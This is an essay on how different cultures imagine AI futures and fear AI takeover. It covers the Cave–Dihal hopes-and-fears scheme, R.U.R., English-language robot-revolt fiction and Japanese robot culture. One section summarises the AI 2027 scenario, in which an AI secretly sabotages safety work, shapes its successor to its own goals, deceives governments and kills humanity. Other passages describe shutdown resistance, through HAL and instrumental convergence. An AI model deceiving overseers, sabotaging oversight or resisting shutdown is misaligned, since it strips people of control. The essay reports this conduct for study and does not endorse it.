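# Cross-cultural differences in imagined AI futures and fears of AI takeover

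## What is being compared: stories, public fears and expert scenarios

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) lists them as the oldest known example of something like AI. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) traces the tradition in the Middle East and North Africa to the Islamic Golden Age, between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. The plot most readers will know, the rebellion narrative, is modern. In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) and the American film *The Terminator* (1984), machines that people built to serve them turn on humanity and try to destroy it.

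Some present-day warnings about AI also end with machines in charge. If these warnings are persuasive because their plot is familiar, people who grew up with other stories might imagine and fear something else. Testing this requires comparing stories, opinions and forecasts from several parts of the world without confusing one with another.

### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

Suppose a country puts an AI system in charge of its electricity grid. The engineers want a reliable supply, but they trained the system to keep complaints low, and it learns to do so by making the complaints line hard to reach. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. If the engineers then try to shut the system down and find that it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach, they face a loss of control. Policymakers and researchers use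 this term for AI systems that act outside human oversight with no clear way for people to regain control.

An AI takeover is a far larger event, in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future without human consent. A takeover would have happened if systems like the one on the grid also controlled the armies, the banks and the means of communication, and people could do nothing to change that.

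A misaligned AI system has not taken over if its operators can still switch it off, and a system that has escaped its operators may do harm without ruling anybody. A takeover could also happen without a revolt, if people handed over one decision after another until they had no practical way to take them back. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AI systems called Minds govern a whole society, and whether this counts as a takeover depends on whether the citizens agreed to it.

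An AI narrative is a story, fictional or not, about what intelligent machines are and what they will do. Examples include a novel about a robot butler and a newspaper article that predicts the end of office work. The Royal Society includes stories about any machine that people consider intelligent, whether the storyteller calls it a robot, an android or an automaton. This broad definition lets scholars compare a Greek myth with a film, but it also means that the machines in the stories may have little in common with the software that engineers call AI.

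Stories with very different settings can describe the same kind of future. A scenario region is a group of possible AI futures that match on a few chosen variables, such as who acts and how control passes. *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* belong to one region because in both the machines take control by force. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* belongs to another because people lose control of their lives without being attacked. They depend on a vast automatic system, and worship it, until it fails.

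### Stories, publics and experts

A culture's stories show what some of its authors and film-makers chose to depict. Surveys show how a sample of its public answered particular wording on a particular date. Forecasts and warnings by researchers and officials are claims about what will or could happen. Writers on AI and culture often infer from friendly robots in Japanese films that the Japanese do not fear AI, and from that what Japanese researchers expect, but each inference needs its own evidence.

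Storytellers are not a representative sample of the public. Dihal and colleagues point out that literary fiction in the Arab world relies on Modern Standard Arabic, a mainly written language, so illiteracy limits who can write fiction about the future. The needs of drama also shape stories. The Royal Society attributes the many humanoid robots on screen partly to the fact that film and television require bodies, and an actor can play a robot more easily than a distributed program. These robots may therefore reflect the medium more than anyone's beliefs about technology.

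People can know a story about AI without believing it, and can fear something they have never come across in a story, so a list of the best-known stories would not reveal what the public fears or expects. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom separately whether they had heard of each prospect, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. Only 20% had heard the idea that people might come to prefer AI's company to that of other humans, yet 51% were concerned about it and 18% thought it likely to come true. For AI weapons that strengthen the military, 30% had heard the idea and 42% thought it likely.

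Unlike stories and public fears, expert scenarios can be right or wrong about the world. Even if every film in a country showed a robot revolt and every citizen feared one, an engineer could not infer from this whether a particular system will resist being switched off. Nor does a warning from a country's leading computer scientists show that its public is worried. In an official paper, a government may stress or play down a danger for policy reasons that have little to do with anyone's private beliefs.

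Stories, public fears and expert scenarios influence one another. France's national AI strategy refers to English-language science fiction, as Dihal and colleagues note. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal describes a US Navy report that cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules of conduct for his fictional robots. She calls the laws "a storytelling device". Such references show that a document's writers knew the fiction, but not that it produced their conclusions, let alone that those conclusions are false. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that apocalyptic stories may damage confidence in useful applications, but that fiction also lets the public examine a frightening scenario and either dismiss it or begin to take it seriously.

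The phrase "AI narrative" covers stories, public fears and expert scenarios alike. A government's strategy paper, for example, is both a narrative about what machines will do and an official forecast. Genre alone is therefore not enough to separate the categories, and readers also need to consider whose view each document records and what claim it can support.

### Four hopes and four fears

The most widely used classification of AI stories comes from Stephen Cave, a philosopher, and Kanta Dihal, a scholar of science communication, both then at Cambridge. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a corresponding fear.

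| Hope | What AI would provide | Fear | How the hope goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives, through better medicine | Inhumanity | People lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | People become redundant |
| Gratification | Pleasure, entertainment, a perfect friend | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
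| Dominance | Power over others, through new means of defence | Uprising | The machines turn against their owners |

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A ruler who wants dominance, for instance, needs weapons that are strong and can act on their own, but the same qualities would make the weapons dangerous if the ruler lost control of them. Cave and Dihal argue that all the hopes are unstable in this way, because whatever would fulfil each one also makes the matching fear possible. The British survey gives this argument some support. Respondents saw the eight prospects one at a time in random order, rather than in pairs, and still tended to be more worried than excited by two of the supposed hopes, gratification and dominance.

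Uprising is the only fear on the list that describes a revolt, but others also bear on takeover. People who have become obsolete, or who would rather consult machines than their neighbours, could lose their say over the future without any violence. In the original article, uprising means that AI "will turn against us", and in the Royal Society's version machines enslave or destroy humans. The survey gave the public a much milder statement, that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". A person can agree with that without imagining a rebellion. Cave and colleagues also acknowledge a mistake in the wording of obsolescence, which mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs and so overlapped with alienation.

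The larger limitation is the choice of works. Cave and colleagues state that they derived the eight categories from Anglophone Western portrayals. Three hundred works that are chiefly Western and in English can show which themes recur in that body of writing, but not whether the themes are universal. That question would remain open even if readers in Seoul or Lagos recognised all eight. They might do so because people everywhere want long lives and fear for their livelihoods, or because they have seen the same American films. Sorting Chinese or Yoruba stories into the eight categories also risks circularity, because a researcher will find stories to fit the categories and may overlook whatever fits none of them. Cave and colleagues recommend that researchers test the list in other countries and develop further frameworks alongside it.

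### The Global AI Narratives project

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave and Dihal worked, set up a project to do this in 2018. The project grew out of an earlier collaboration with the Royal Society. That collaboration brought together more than 150 experts in four workshops but covered only the English-speaking West, mainly the United Kingdom. It found a preoccupation with humanlike robots, a tendency to extremes of optimism or pessimism, and a lack of variety among the storytellers. Slides from the later project, put online by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, include a picture of the Terminator with a caption saying the team had grown tired of seeing it.

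Global AI Narratives ran until 2022. Its organisers wanted to learn how different cultures perceive the risks and benefits of AI and what shapes those perceptions, to circulate stories from regions that the international debate had neglected, and to connect local scholars with writers and artists. They originally planned ten one- or two-day workshops outside the United Kingdom and North America, though Dihal and colleagues (2021) give the number as eleven. One workshop was held in Tokyo in September 2018. Another, in Cairo in October 2019, had panels in English and Arabic on popular culture, Western views of AI and whether an Arab futurism exists.

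The project's main result is *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection that Cave and Dihal edited for Oxford University Press. Its 25 chapters are arranged by region, from Europe through the Americas and the Pacific to Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and the material ranges from ancient Chinese philosophy to South Korean policy papers and an Italian comic strip about an android. This range is a strength, but the book does not show what "Korea" or "Chile" as a whole thinks about AI, because a chapter on policy discourse or novels documents only the views of officials or novelists. The organisers looked for neglected visions of AI and invited specialists who knew them, so the collection is good evidence that such visions exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

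In presenting the book, Oxford University Press makes the strong claim that Hollywood narratives dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond". Dihal and colleagues similarly write that *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* (2004) have shaped what people think AI is. Ho and Hoang (2024), two scholars in Hanoi, fear that the spread of Western stories will drive out local ones. Their review of the book, *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, has not been peer reviewed.

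All of these are claims about what people believe, but the support for them comes mostly from the study of stories and from expert discussion. The British survey adds little. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Films can shape a person's ideas without coming up in a definition, and Cave and colleagues think the number is too small to support a conclusion. Dihal and colleagues report that narratives have a less explicit influence in the Middle East and North Africa than in the Anglophone world, though they find that Western ideas of progress strongly influence the region's hopes for technology. American films reach much of the world, but only evidence about people outside the English-speaking countries can show how far those films shape what they expect from AI.

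### Companions, servants and collective partners

Much of the difference between traditions is in the role a machine has among people before anything goes wrong. One such role is the companion, a machine imagined as a friend or family member of particular people. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about such a bond with an artificial intelligence that has an animal avatar.

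A servant is a machine that does labour or acts as a weapon under human command. Examples from Greek legend include Hephaestus's golden attendants and Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. Dihal and colleagues found that people in the Middle East and North Africa also often imagine robots as servants, usually female domestic helpers.

A collective partner is a machine that belongs or contributes to a shared order, with duties on both sides. An example would be an AI system that advises a village on its water, where the village has a duty to maintain the system and listen to its advice. A collective partner differs from a companion because its ties are to a community rather than to one owner or friend, and from a servant because people have duties to it.

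These labels describe roles within a work, and a single work can use several. C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a servant, working as a translator and diplomat, and also a friend to the heroes. Roles can change during a plot, as when the robots of *R.U.R.* begin as servants and end as conquerors. A role also doesn't determine how a story ends. The golden attendants stay loyal to their master, so Western literature contains obedient machines as well as rebels, and a friendly robot in a Japanese or Indian story doesn't prove that its author or tradition excluded hostile ones.

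## Rebellion from R.U.R. to present-day English-language scenarios

The story of the robot revolt, which critics often call Western, came into English from Czech. Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, named after Rossum's Universal Robots, the company that makes the robots, in Prague in 1920, two years after Czechoslovakia became independent. By 1923 the play had appeared in thirty languages, and a Tokyo theatre staged it in 1924. Čapek credited his brother Josef with the word "robot", which comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their landlords.

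English-speaking audiences received a shortened version of the play. Paul Selver translated and Nigel Playfair adapted the text, printed as Čapek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. It leaves out one of the two robot leaders and most of the closing speech, and both cuts affect what the revolt seems to mean.

### What happens in *R.U.R.*

Čapek's robots are made of flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes an artificial living substance in kneading troughs, grows livers and brains in vats and spins nerves on a mill. Old Rossum, the scientist who discovered the substance, wanted to prove God unnecessary by making real people. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted to make workers. He reasoned that the best worker is the cheapest, so he left out everything that raised the cost without contributing to the work, such as pleasure and a love of music. When the play opens, a robot costs $150,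 down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, food included. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects robots to make goods so plentiful that poverty will end and nobody will have to work.

In R.U.R., Helena Glory arrives at the robot factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which wants to free the robots and pay them wages. The managers are amused, since robots want nothing that they could buy. They admit that a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. They treat this "Robot's Cramp" as a mechanical fault and send the robot to the stamping mill to be ground up. Helena thinks the cramp is a sign of a soul. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, is meanwhile developing nerves that feel pain, but only because robots that feel no pain damage themselves.

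By the next act, ten years later, Helena has married Domin. American workers have revolted against the robots and smashed them, and people have armed other robots to suppress the workers. Governments have since bought robots as soldiers. Newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders, and that no births have been recorded for a week. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders, governments and manufacturers want more robots. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the people whom robots have freed from labour as too lazy to work. Humanity is thus dwindling while most robots still obey orders.

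Helena has by now persuaded Gall to make robots more like people, hoping they will understand people better and hate them less. Over three years he secretly alters a few hundred of them, mainly in what he calls their irritability. One of them, Radius, who works in the library, smashes statues, refuses orders and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". She saves him from the stamping mill, and he later leads the attack on the island.

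The revolt succeeds because robots already do the work that power depends on. They serve as soldiers and sailors, outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and quickly take over the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Their manifesto orders robots everywhere to kill all people, spare the factories, mines and raw materials, and then return to work. On the island, the managers plan to bargain with Rossum's manuscript, the only instructions for making robots, but Helena burnt both copies that morning because she wanted the factory to close. When the power station falls, the electric fence fails, and the robots kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

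During the siege the managers argue over who is to blame. Gall blames his own alterations to the robots. Busman, the business manager, replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and that the real cause is how many robots the company made. His speech is longer in David Wyllie's unabridged translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, where he compares each greedy new order to a pebble added to an avalanche. Alquist blames the whole company for pursuing profit and progress. Čapek leaves the dispute open. The plot depends on both causes, since Radius would have no army without the millions of ordinary robots, and those robots had shown no wish to rule before the altered ones appeared.

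A year after the massacre, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles turning, though nobody is left to use what they make. They cannot reproduce, eight million have died during the year, and within twenty years none will remain. They offer Alquist the earth in exchange for the lost formula, but he is a builder and cannot reconstruct it. He meets two robots, Primus and another Helena, who have fallen in love. To test them, he threatens to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them go, and the 1923 version ends with him naming them Adam and Eve.

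In the full text, Alquist then proclaims that man will be lord of the universe again. Critics who found the play merely bleak disappointed Čapek, who meant it to express faith that humanity would survive in another form. The best-known robot revolt therefore ends with humans almost extinct and robots as their heirs.

### From *Frankenstein* to *The Matrix*

English-language writers had imagined dangerous creations long before they had the word "robot". In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living being, abandons it and suffers its revenge. The creature is more like a rejected child than a servant. Shelley adds to the tradition a fear that created beings could multiply. Victor refuses to make his creature a mate because their descendants might endanger the human species.

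In an 1863 article and then in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler treated machines as a form of life that evolves far faster than people do. His machines have no grievance against people, but they threaten to replace them by continuing to improve. The citizens of Erewhon ban machinery while they still can.

From the late 1920s, American pulp magazines carried many stories in which robots turn on their makers. Isaac Asimov grew tired of the plot and called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex. He argued that people who make dangerous tools build in protection, such as a handle on a knife, and that robot makers would do the same. His Three Laws of Robotics, set out in the story "Runaround" (1942), forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself only when this conflicts with neither duty.

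Many of Asimov's own plots are about these safeguards going wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that manage the world economy conclude that they must protect humanity as a whole. They quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence, and people no longer decide their own future. Jack Williamson's more frightening "With Folded Hands" (1947) also depicts a takeover by machines that faithfully follow a rule. His robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they stop people from doing anything risky and drug those who remain unhappy.

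By the 1960s the typical fictional AI was a computer in charge of a vital system. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons so that no person can start a war by mistake. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and together they prevent war by ruling the world, using the missiles to force both governments to obey.

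HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after they consider disconnecting it. HAL believes the mission would fail without it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it was ordered to keep the mission's purpose secret from the astronauts. The film is about a single ship rather than humanity's future, but later stories took from it the idea of a machine that kills to avoid being switched off.

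*The Terminator* (1984) combines this motive with the military setting of *Colossus*. Skynet, an American defence network, judges all people to be a threat and starts a nuclear war, and its robots hunt the survivors. In the sequel, Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down. *The Matrix* (1999) begins long after such a war. Machines grow people as a source of energy and keep them docile in a simulated world, so most of humanity doesn't know a takeover has happened.

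English-language fiction also has many friendly machines. Robbie, in one of Asimov's earliest stories, is a child's nursemaid and playmate. Data is an officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and the title characters of *The Iron Giant* (1999) and *WALL-E* (2008) save people. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer named Mike is the narrator's best friend and helps the Moon's colonists win independence. By the end, Mike controls so much that he could have ruled the colony himself, but an explosion destroys his personality. Even *Terminator 2* (1991) has a robot that protects a boy from another robot.

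### Robots as slaves

Many critics read robot rebellions as slave revolts, as Kanta Dihal does in her essay *Enslaved Minds* (2020). *R.U.R.* strongly supports this reading. When Helena says her town council engaged some robots, Domin tells her that customers buy robots rather than hire them. He dreams of an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". The Humanity League resembles an anti-slavery society, and Helena objects when Domin offers to have his secretary, a robot, cut open to settle an argument. After the first reports of revolt, Domin plans to make robots of different colours and languages in separate countries, so they will hate one another and never unite against people.

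The literary scholar Kamila Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, finds a more exact model in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In Hegel's account, two people fight for recognition, and the one more willing to risk death becomes the master. But the master comes to depend on what the slave makes, while the slave gains skill and independence through work. Radius describes a similar relationship when he complains to Helena that robots can do everything and people only give orders.

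Kinyon supports her reading with a detail of Czech grammar. Czech speakers can leave out the word for "I", and Radius does so when he says he wants no lord and wants to be lord of others. He first uses it when he says he wants to be lord of humans. His victory defeats its purpose, because a master needs someone to recognise him and Radius has had nearly all of humanity killed.

Kinyon's analysis also shows a limit of the slave-revolt reading. Radius speaks for all robots in the manifesto, but Kinyon argues that his language of common interest hides a personal desire for power, and she likens him to Čapek's portrayals of communist leaders. The Czech original has a second robot leader, Damon, who believes in sacrifice for the good of the group. Selver and Playfair removed Damon and gave some of his lines to Radius, so English-speaking audiences saw a rebellion with a single, power-hungry leader.

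The rebels do not gain much freedom either. They declare in their manifesto that work must not stop, and in Wyllie's translation Radius orders the robots back to work after his victory speech. People who rose against slavery already had wills and families and fought to escape their masters, whereas most of Čapek's robots want nothing, and the few that Gall alters want to dominate. If the play is an allegory of slavery, it comes uncomfortably close to the slaveholders' warning that freed slaves would massacre everyone else.

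Other stories vary in how well they fit the pattern of the rebellious slave. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a manufactured worker with a four-year lifespan tells the man hunting him that to live in fear is to be a slave. *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of short films set in the world of *The Matrix*, traces the war to machines that people owned and abused. The rebel robots in the 2003 version of *Battlestar Galactica* are former servants of humanity. Colossus and HAL, by contrast, neither want freedom nor protest against cruelty. Colossus is alarming because its designers got the peace they asked for, and calling it a rebellious slave would hide that. Butler's machines fit no better, since the fear in *Erewhon* is that people will become the servants.

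Slavery therefore explains part of the rebellion tradition, especially stories about artificial workers who look human. It explains much less about stories in which people give a computer authority and then cannot take it back, which are the stories most like recent technical scenarios.

### *AI 2027* as a technical scenario

A technical scenario is a forecast told as a sequence of events. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander writes a widely read blog. The story proceeds month by month and has two endings. When the five published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI systems to surpass people, though they were far from certain.

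The main actors in AI 2027 are companies, governments and AI systems. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, so that each version helps build the next. China steals one version and concentrates its AI efforts in a rival company, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies, and its human staff struggle to follow what the copies do.

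Agent-4 becomes misaligned through ordinary training, which rewards success at tasks while the checks on its honesty catch only some kinds of deception. It comes to value success and further AI progress, and it treats the company's safety rules as constraints to work around, much as a profit-seeking executive might treat regulations. OpenBrain then has it help design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its safety work, which suggests that it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work.

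The evidence is worrying but not conclusive, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide what to do. They could stop using Agent-4 and go back to an earlier system, but DeepCent is only about two months behind. The two endings diverge at this decision.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-5 proves extremely useful, and its advice wins over officials who might otherwise restrain it. The government lets it design weapons and run new robot factories because China is doing the same with its own AI system, which is also misaligned. The two systems then negotiate what looks to people like a peace treaty. Both countries agree to replace the two systems with a shared successor, which is supposed to enforce the treaty but serves the AI systems instead. By this point people have lost control, though daily life is comfortable and there has been no fighting.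 In 2030 the successor decides that people are in the way of its expansion, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and keeps scans of some of their brains.

In the other ending, the committee slows down. It brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. People keep control, but a small group of officials and executives now has enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ending more hopeful but do not offer it as a recommendation.

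| Work | Who acts | How control passes | Why the machines act | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Robot workers and soldiers under altered leaders | Armed revolt | Contempt for people and a desire to rule | All but one die |
| *Colossus* | Two defence computers | Nuclear threats, after governments hand over the missiles | Their purpose is to prevent war | They live under the computers' rule |
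| *The Terminator* | A defence network | A surprise nuclear attack | It sees people as a threat | Survivors fight on |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI research systems, with companies and governments | Deception, useful advice and a false treaty | People stand in the way of other goals | Nearly all die |

*AI 2027* keeps much of the plot of the older stories. People build machines to work for them, the machines act against them, and in one ending humanity dies. The military rivalry resembles the one in *Colossus*, where an American system and a Soviet system also reach an agreement with each other. It also has a parallel in *R.U.R.*, where every government wants more robots for its army and Gall says that nobody has the courage to stop production. Busman's explanation that demand drove the company on, whatever its managers intended, applies almost as well to OpenBrain.

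The grievance disappears in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The AI system Agent-4 does not resent its work or want recognition, and it never announces a revolt. The takeover requires only three conditions: a system with goals its makers did not intend, enough ability to hide them, and people who keep giving it more authority. Almost any goal gives a system reason to resist being shut down, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, whose engineers have no malice toward the ants.

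Researchers' scenarios also have fewer battles than fiction, where a small group of heroes often fights back and Skynet sends humanoid robots to chase individual people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have no chance to resist because the attack comes years after they have handed over control. Other researchers describe a gradual loss of human influence with no attack at all.

### The influence of fiction on the forecasters

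Some early warnings about AI referred to fiction. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*. His wartime colleague I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Good remarked that this point seldom came up outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so research also influenced film.

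Like the US Navy report's citation of Asimov's laws, these references don't show that fiction produced the conclusions. Good's argument depends on the claim that machines can improve their own design, which readers can examine without knowing the fiction.

Stories about machine takeover can also inspire people to build new technology. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is about a telephone network that becomes intelligent and takes over the world, and Tim Berners-Lee has named it among his inspirations for the World Wide Web.

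The only direct evidence for *AI 2027* is what Kokotajlo and colleagues have said about their method. They list trends in computing and AI performance, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, earlier forecasts and war games, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments. They do not list novels or films. They say they wrote the scenario one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, and added the more hopeful version after finishing the race ending. Alexander, who has also written a novel, rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

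This account shows how fiction shaped the presentation, but not whether it shaped the forecast. Stories may influence what authors find plausible without their noticing, and a list of methods would not reveal that influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a "good story bias", a tendency to favour futures that would make a good plot. *AI 2027* may reflect this bias, since it includes a secret conspiracy, a leaked memo and a decisive vote. Each such detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as described.

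Showing that *The Terminator* influenced *AI 2027* would take more than a resemblance. Good evidence would be an early draft, an interview in which one of its authors traced a step to a film, or a step that made sense only as drama. The shared ending of human extinction is weak evidence, because people could reach it just by reasoning about powerful systems with unintended goals. The details of the attack are some evidence against influence, since Skynet uses nuclear war and hunting robots, while the AI in *AI 2027* uses a pathogen that spreads unnoticed.

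## Japan: robot companions and robot revolts

Japan is the usual counterexample to the narrative of robots rebelling. In the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal names it as the place where people have imagined AI most differently from the English-speaking West. She describes its stories as more positive and more concerned with befriending and working with machines. Her examples are Astro Boy, a robot child with superhuman strength whom she calls "very much the opposite of the Terminator", and Doraemon, a blue robot cat from the future.

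Both characters are as friendly as she says, but Astro Boy's creator had already drawn a robot war on humanity, and one Doraemon film is about a robot army that comes to Earth to enslave humans. So an explanation that accounts only for the friendly robots is incomplete.

### Astro Boy and Doraemon

Osamu Tezuka, the central figure in post-war Japanese comics, or manga, introduced his robot boy, named Atom in Japan, as a supporting character in 1951. He gave the boy his own series the following year. It ran until 1968, and an animated television version began in 1963.

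After his son dies in a road accident, the scientist Dr Tenma builds Atom, a robot that looks like the boy, to replace him. He rejects the robot because it does not grow, and sells it to a circus. Another scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, rescues Atom and builds him a robot family. Atom goes to school and protects people from criminals, monsters and other robots. In his household he is a companion, but most robots in his world are servants, and the law forbids them to harm people.

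The trouble in these stories often starts when a person misuses robots. In "The Greatest Robot on Earth" (1964–65), a deposed sultan orders a robot named Pluto to destroy the world's seven strongest robots. Pluto bears them no ill will and comes to regret what he does. Closer to *R.U.R.* is "The Blue Knight" (1965–66), in which robots persecuted by people establish their own country, and Atom, the standard example of the friendly robot, sides with them in an armed conflict with humanity.

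Fujiko F. Fujio's *Doraemon*, which began in 1969, is gentler. Nobita, a lazy and timid schoolboy, will grow up to ruin his family unless he changes, so a descendant sends the robot Doraemon back from the twenty-second century to improve him. Doraemon lives and eats with Nobita's family and sleeps in a cupboard in the boy's room. In a typical story, Nobita begs for a gadget from Doraemon's pocket to deal with a bully or a test, uses it greedily and suffers for it. The machines cause chaos because a child misuses them, and it ends when he learns his lesson, though he misbehaves again in the next story.

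Doraemon argues with Nobita, scolds him and sometimes refuses to help. But unlike the robots in "With Folded Hands", he never takes anyone's decisions away, and much of the comedy depends on his failure to prevent Nobita's bad ones. A machine that arrives uninvited from the future to change a boy's life could also be the premise of a sinister story.

### Funerals for robot dogs

Some Japanese owners have formed similar attachments to real machines. Between 1999 and 2006 Sony sold Aibo, a robot dog that learned from its owner and could express six programmed emotions. The first 3,000 units for Japan sold out in twenty minutes at 250,000 yen each, and total sales reached 150,000. Sony's engineers had expected buyers to appreciate the advanced technology, but many owners dressed their dogs, had them dance and met other owners to show them off. By 2014 Sony had run out of spare parts and stopped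 repairing the dogs.

*Remembering AIBO* (Satō, 2016) describes how funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, began. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, ran a repair company called A-Fun, which took four months to fix its first Aibo. The company could get parts only by dismantling other Aibos, and people began to donate dogs that no longer worked. Norimatsu and his staff hesitated to take apart something its owner had treasured, so they asked Kōfuku-ji, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo, to hold a memorial service first. In January 2015 the head priest performed one for 17 dogs. He later added pliers and circuit testers to the altar as suitable offerings. At the fourth service, an Aibo programmed by A-Fun's engineers chanted the sutras.

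The April 2018 service was for 114 robot dogs, according to WAMC's *In Japan, Old Robot Dogs Get A Buddhist Send-Off* (2018). *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) reports that this brought the total to about 800. Each dog wears a tag with its name and its owner's name, and A-Fun's employees stand in for the family at the closed ceremony. Some owners send letters. One such owner, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral in Japan* (2018), cried on deciding to say goodbye and asked the company to help other Aibos.

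These owners' feelings seem genuine, but 800 dogs are only about half of one per cent of those Sony sold, and the numbers grew after the press covered the first service. Japanese temples hold similar services for worn-out sewing needles and old dolls, so that people can part with them, so a funeral does not show that the mourners thought the machine was alive. The head priest, Bungen Ōi, told a reporter that "all things have a bit of soul", but he also told Satō that Aibo is a machine without feelings that mirrors its owner's emotions. A soul in this sense has more to do with the owner's relationship with the object than with a mind that has plans, so someone who prays for a robot dog can still fear a computer that runs the power grid.

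Norimatsu attributes people's love of Aibo to its disobedience. Engineers program many personal robots to serve a human master from the start, but Aibo at first ignored its owner's orders and changed slowly over the years, as a child might.

### Religion and the line between natural and artificial

Many writers trace Japan's friendly image of robots to religion. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits can dwell in trees, rocks and other natural things, and many Japanese people have extended this idea to tools. Many Japanese Buddhists believe that everything, including inanimate objects, has Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. By contrast, a Christian who believes that only people have souls may see a thinking robot as an impostor.

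Tezuka himself offered this explanation in a 1982 newspaper interview, which Borody (2013) quotes in *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*. He said that the Japanese do not set man apart from the world around him, and accept robots as easily as they accept insects and rocks. The newspaper article also described Japanese factories where Shinto priests blessed new robots and workers wished the machines good morning.

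Masahiro Mori, an engineer and practising Buddhist, gives the fullest Buddhist version in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). He holds that robots share in Buddha-nature, and Borody reads him as saying that they deserve the same compassion as living beings. In 2006, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, connected Japanese enthusiasm for humanoid robots with the value that Shinto and Buddhism place on the physical world, and American enthusiasm for disembodied AI with Christian hopes of leaving the body behind.

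If religion is the main cause, friendly robots should be about as old and constant as the beliefs behind them, and should also appear in neighbouring countries with similar beliefs. A roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo drew this wider conclusion in an interview with Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, saying that people in Korea, China and Japan could all readily imagine a mind in a stone, a tree or an artificial thing.

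Borody finds the religious explanation only superficially convincing. Japan had the same religions before 1945, when its government used technology for conquest and many of its writers associated machines with terror and degeneration. Religion alone therefore cannot explain why the image of machines later changed.

An object with a spirit can still be hostile. In the *Tsukumogami-ki*, a late medieval picture scroll, household tools are thrown out by their owners after years of service. The tools acquire spirits, resent their owners' ingratitude and go on a murderous rampage. Buddhist guardians subdue them, and the tools then repent and reach enlightenment. This story of manufactured servants rebelling is centuries older than *R.U.R.*, and it depends on the belief that objects can have spirits, since the tools could not resent their owners without them.

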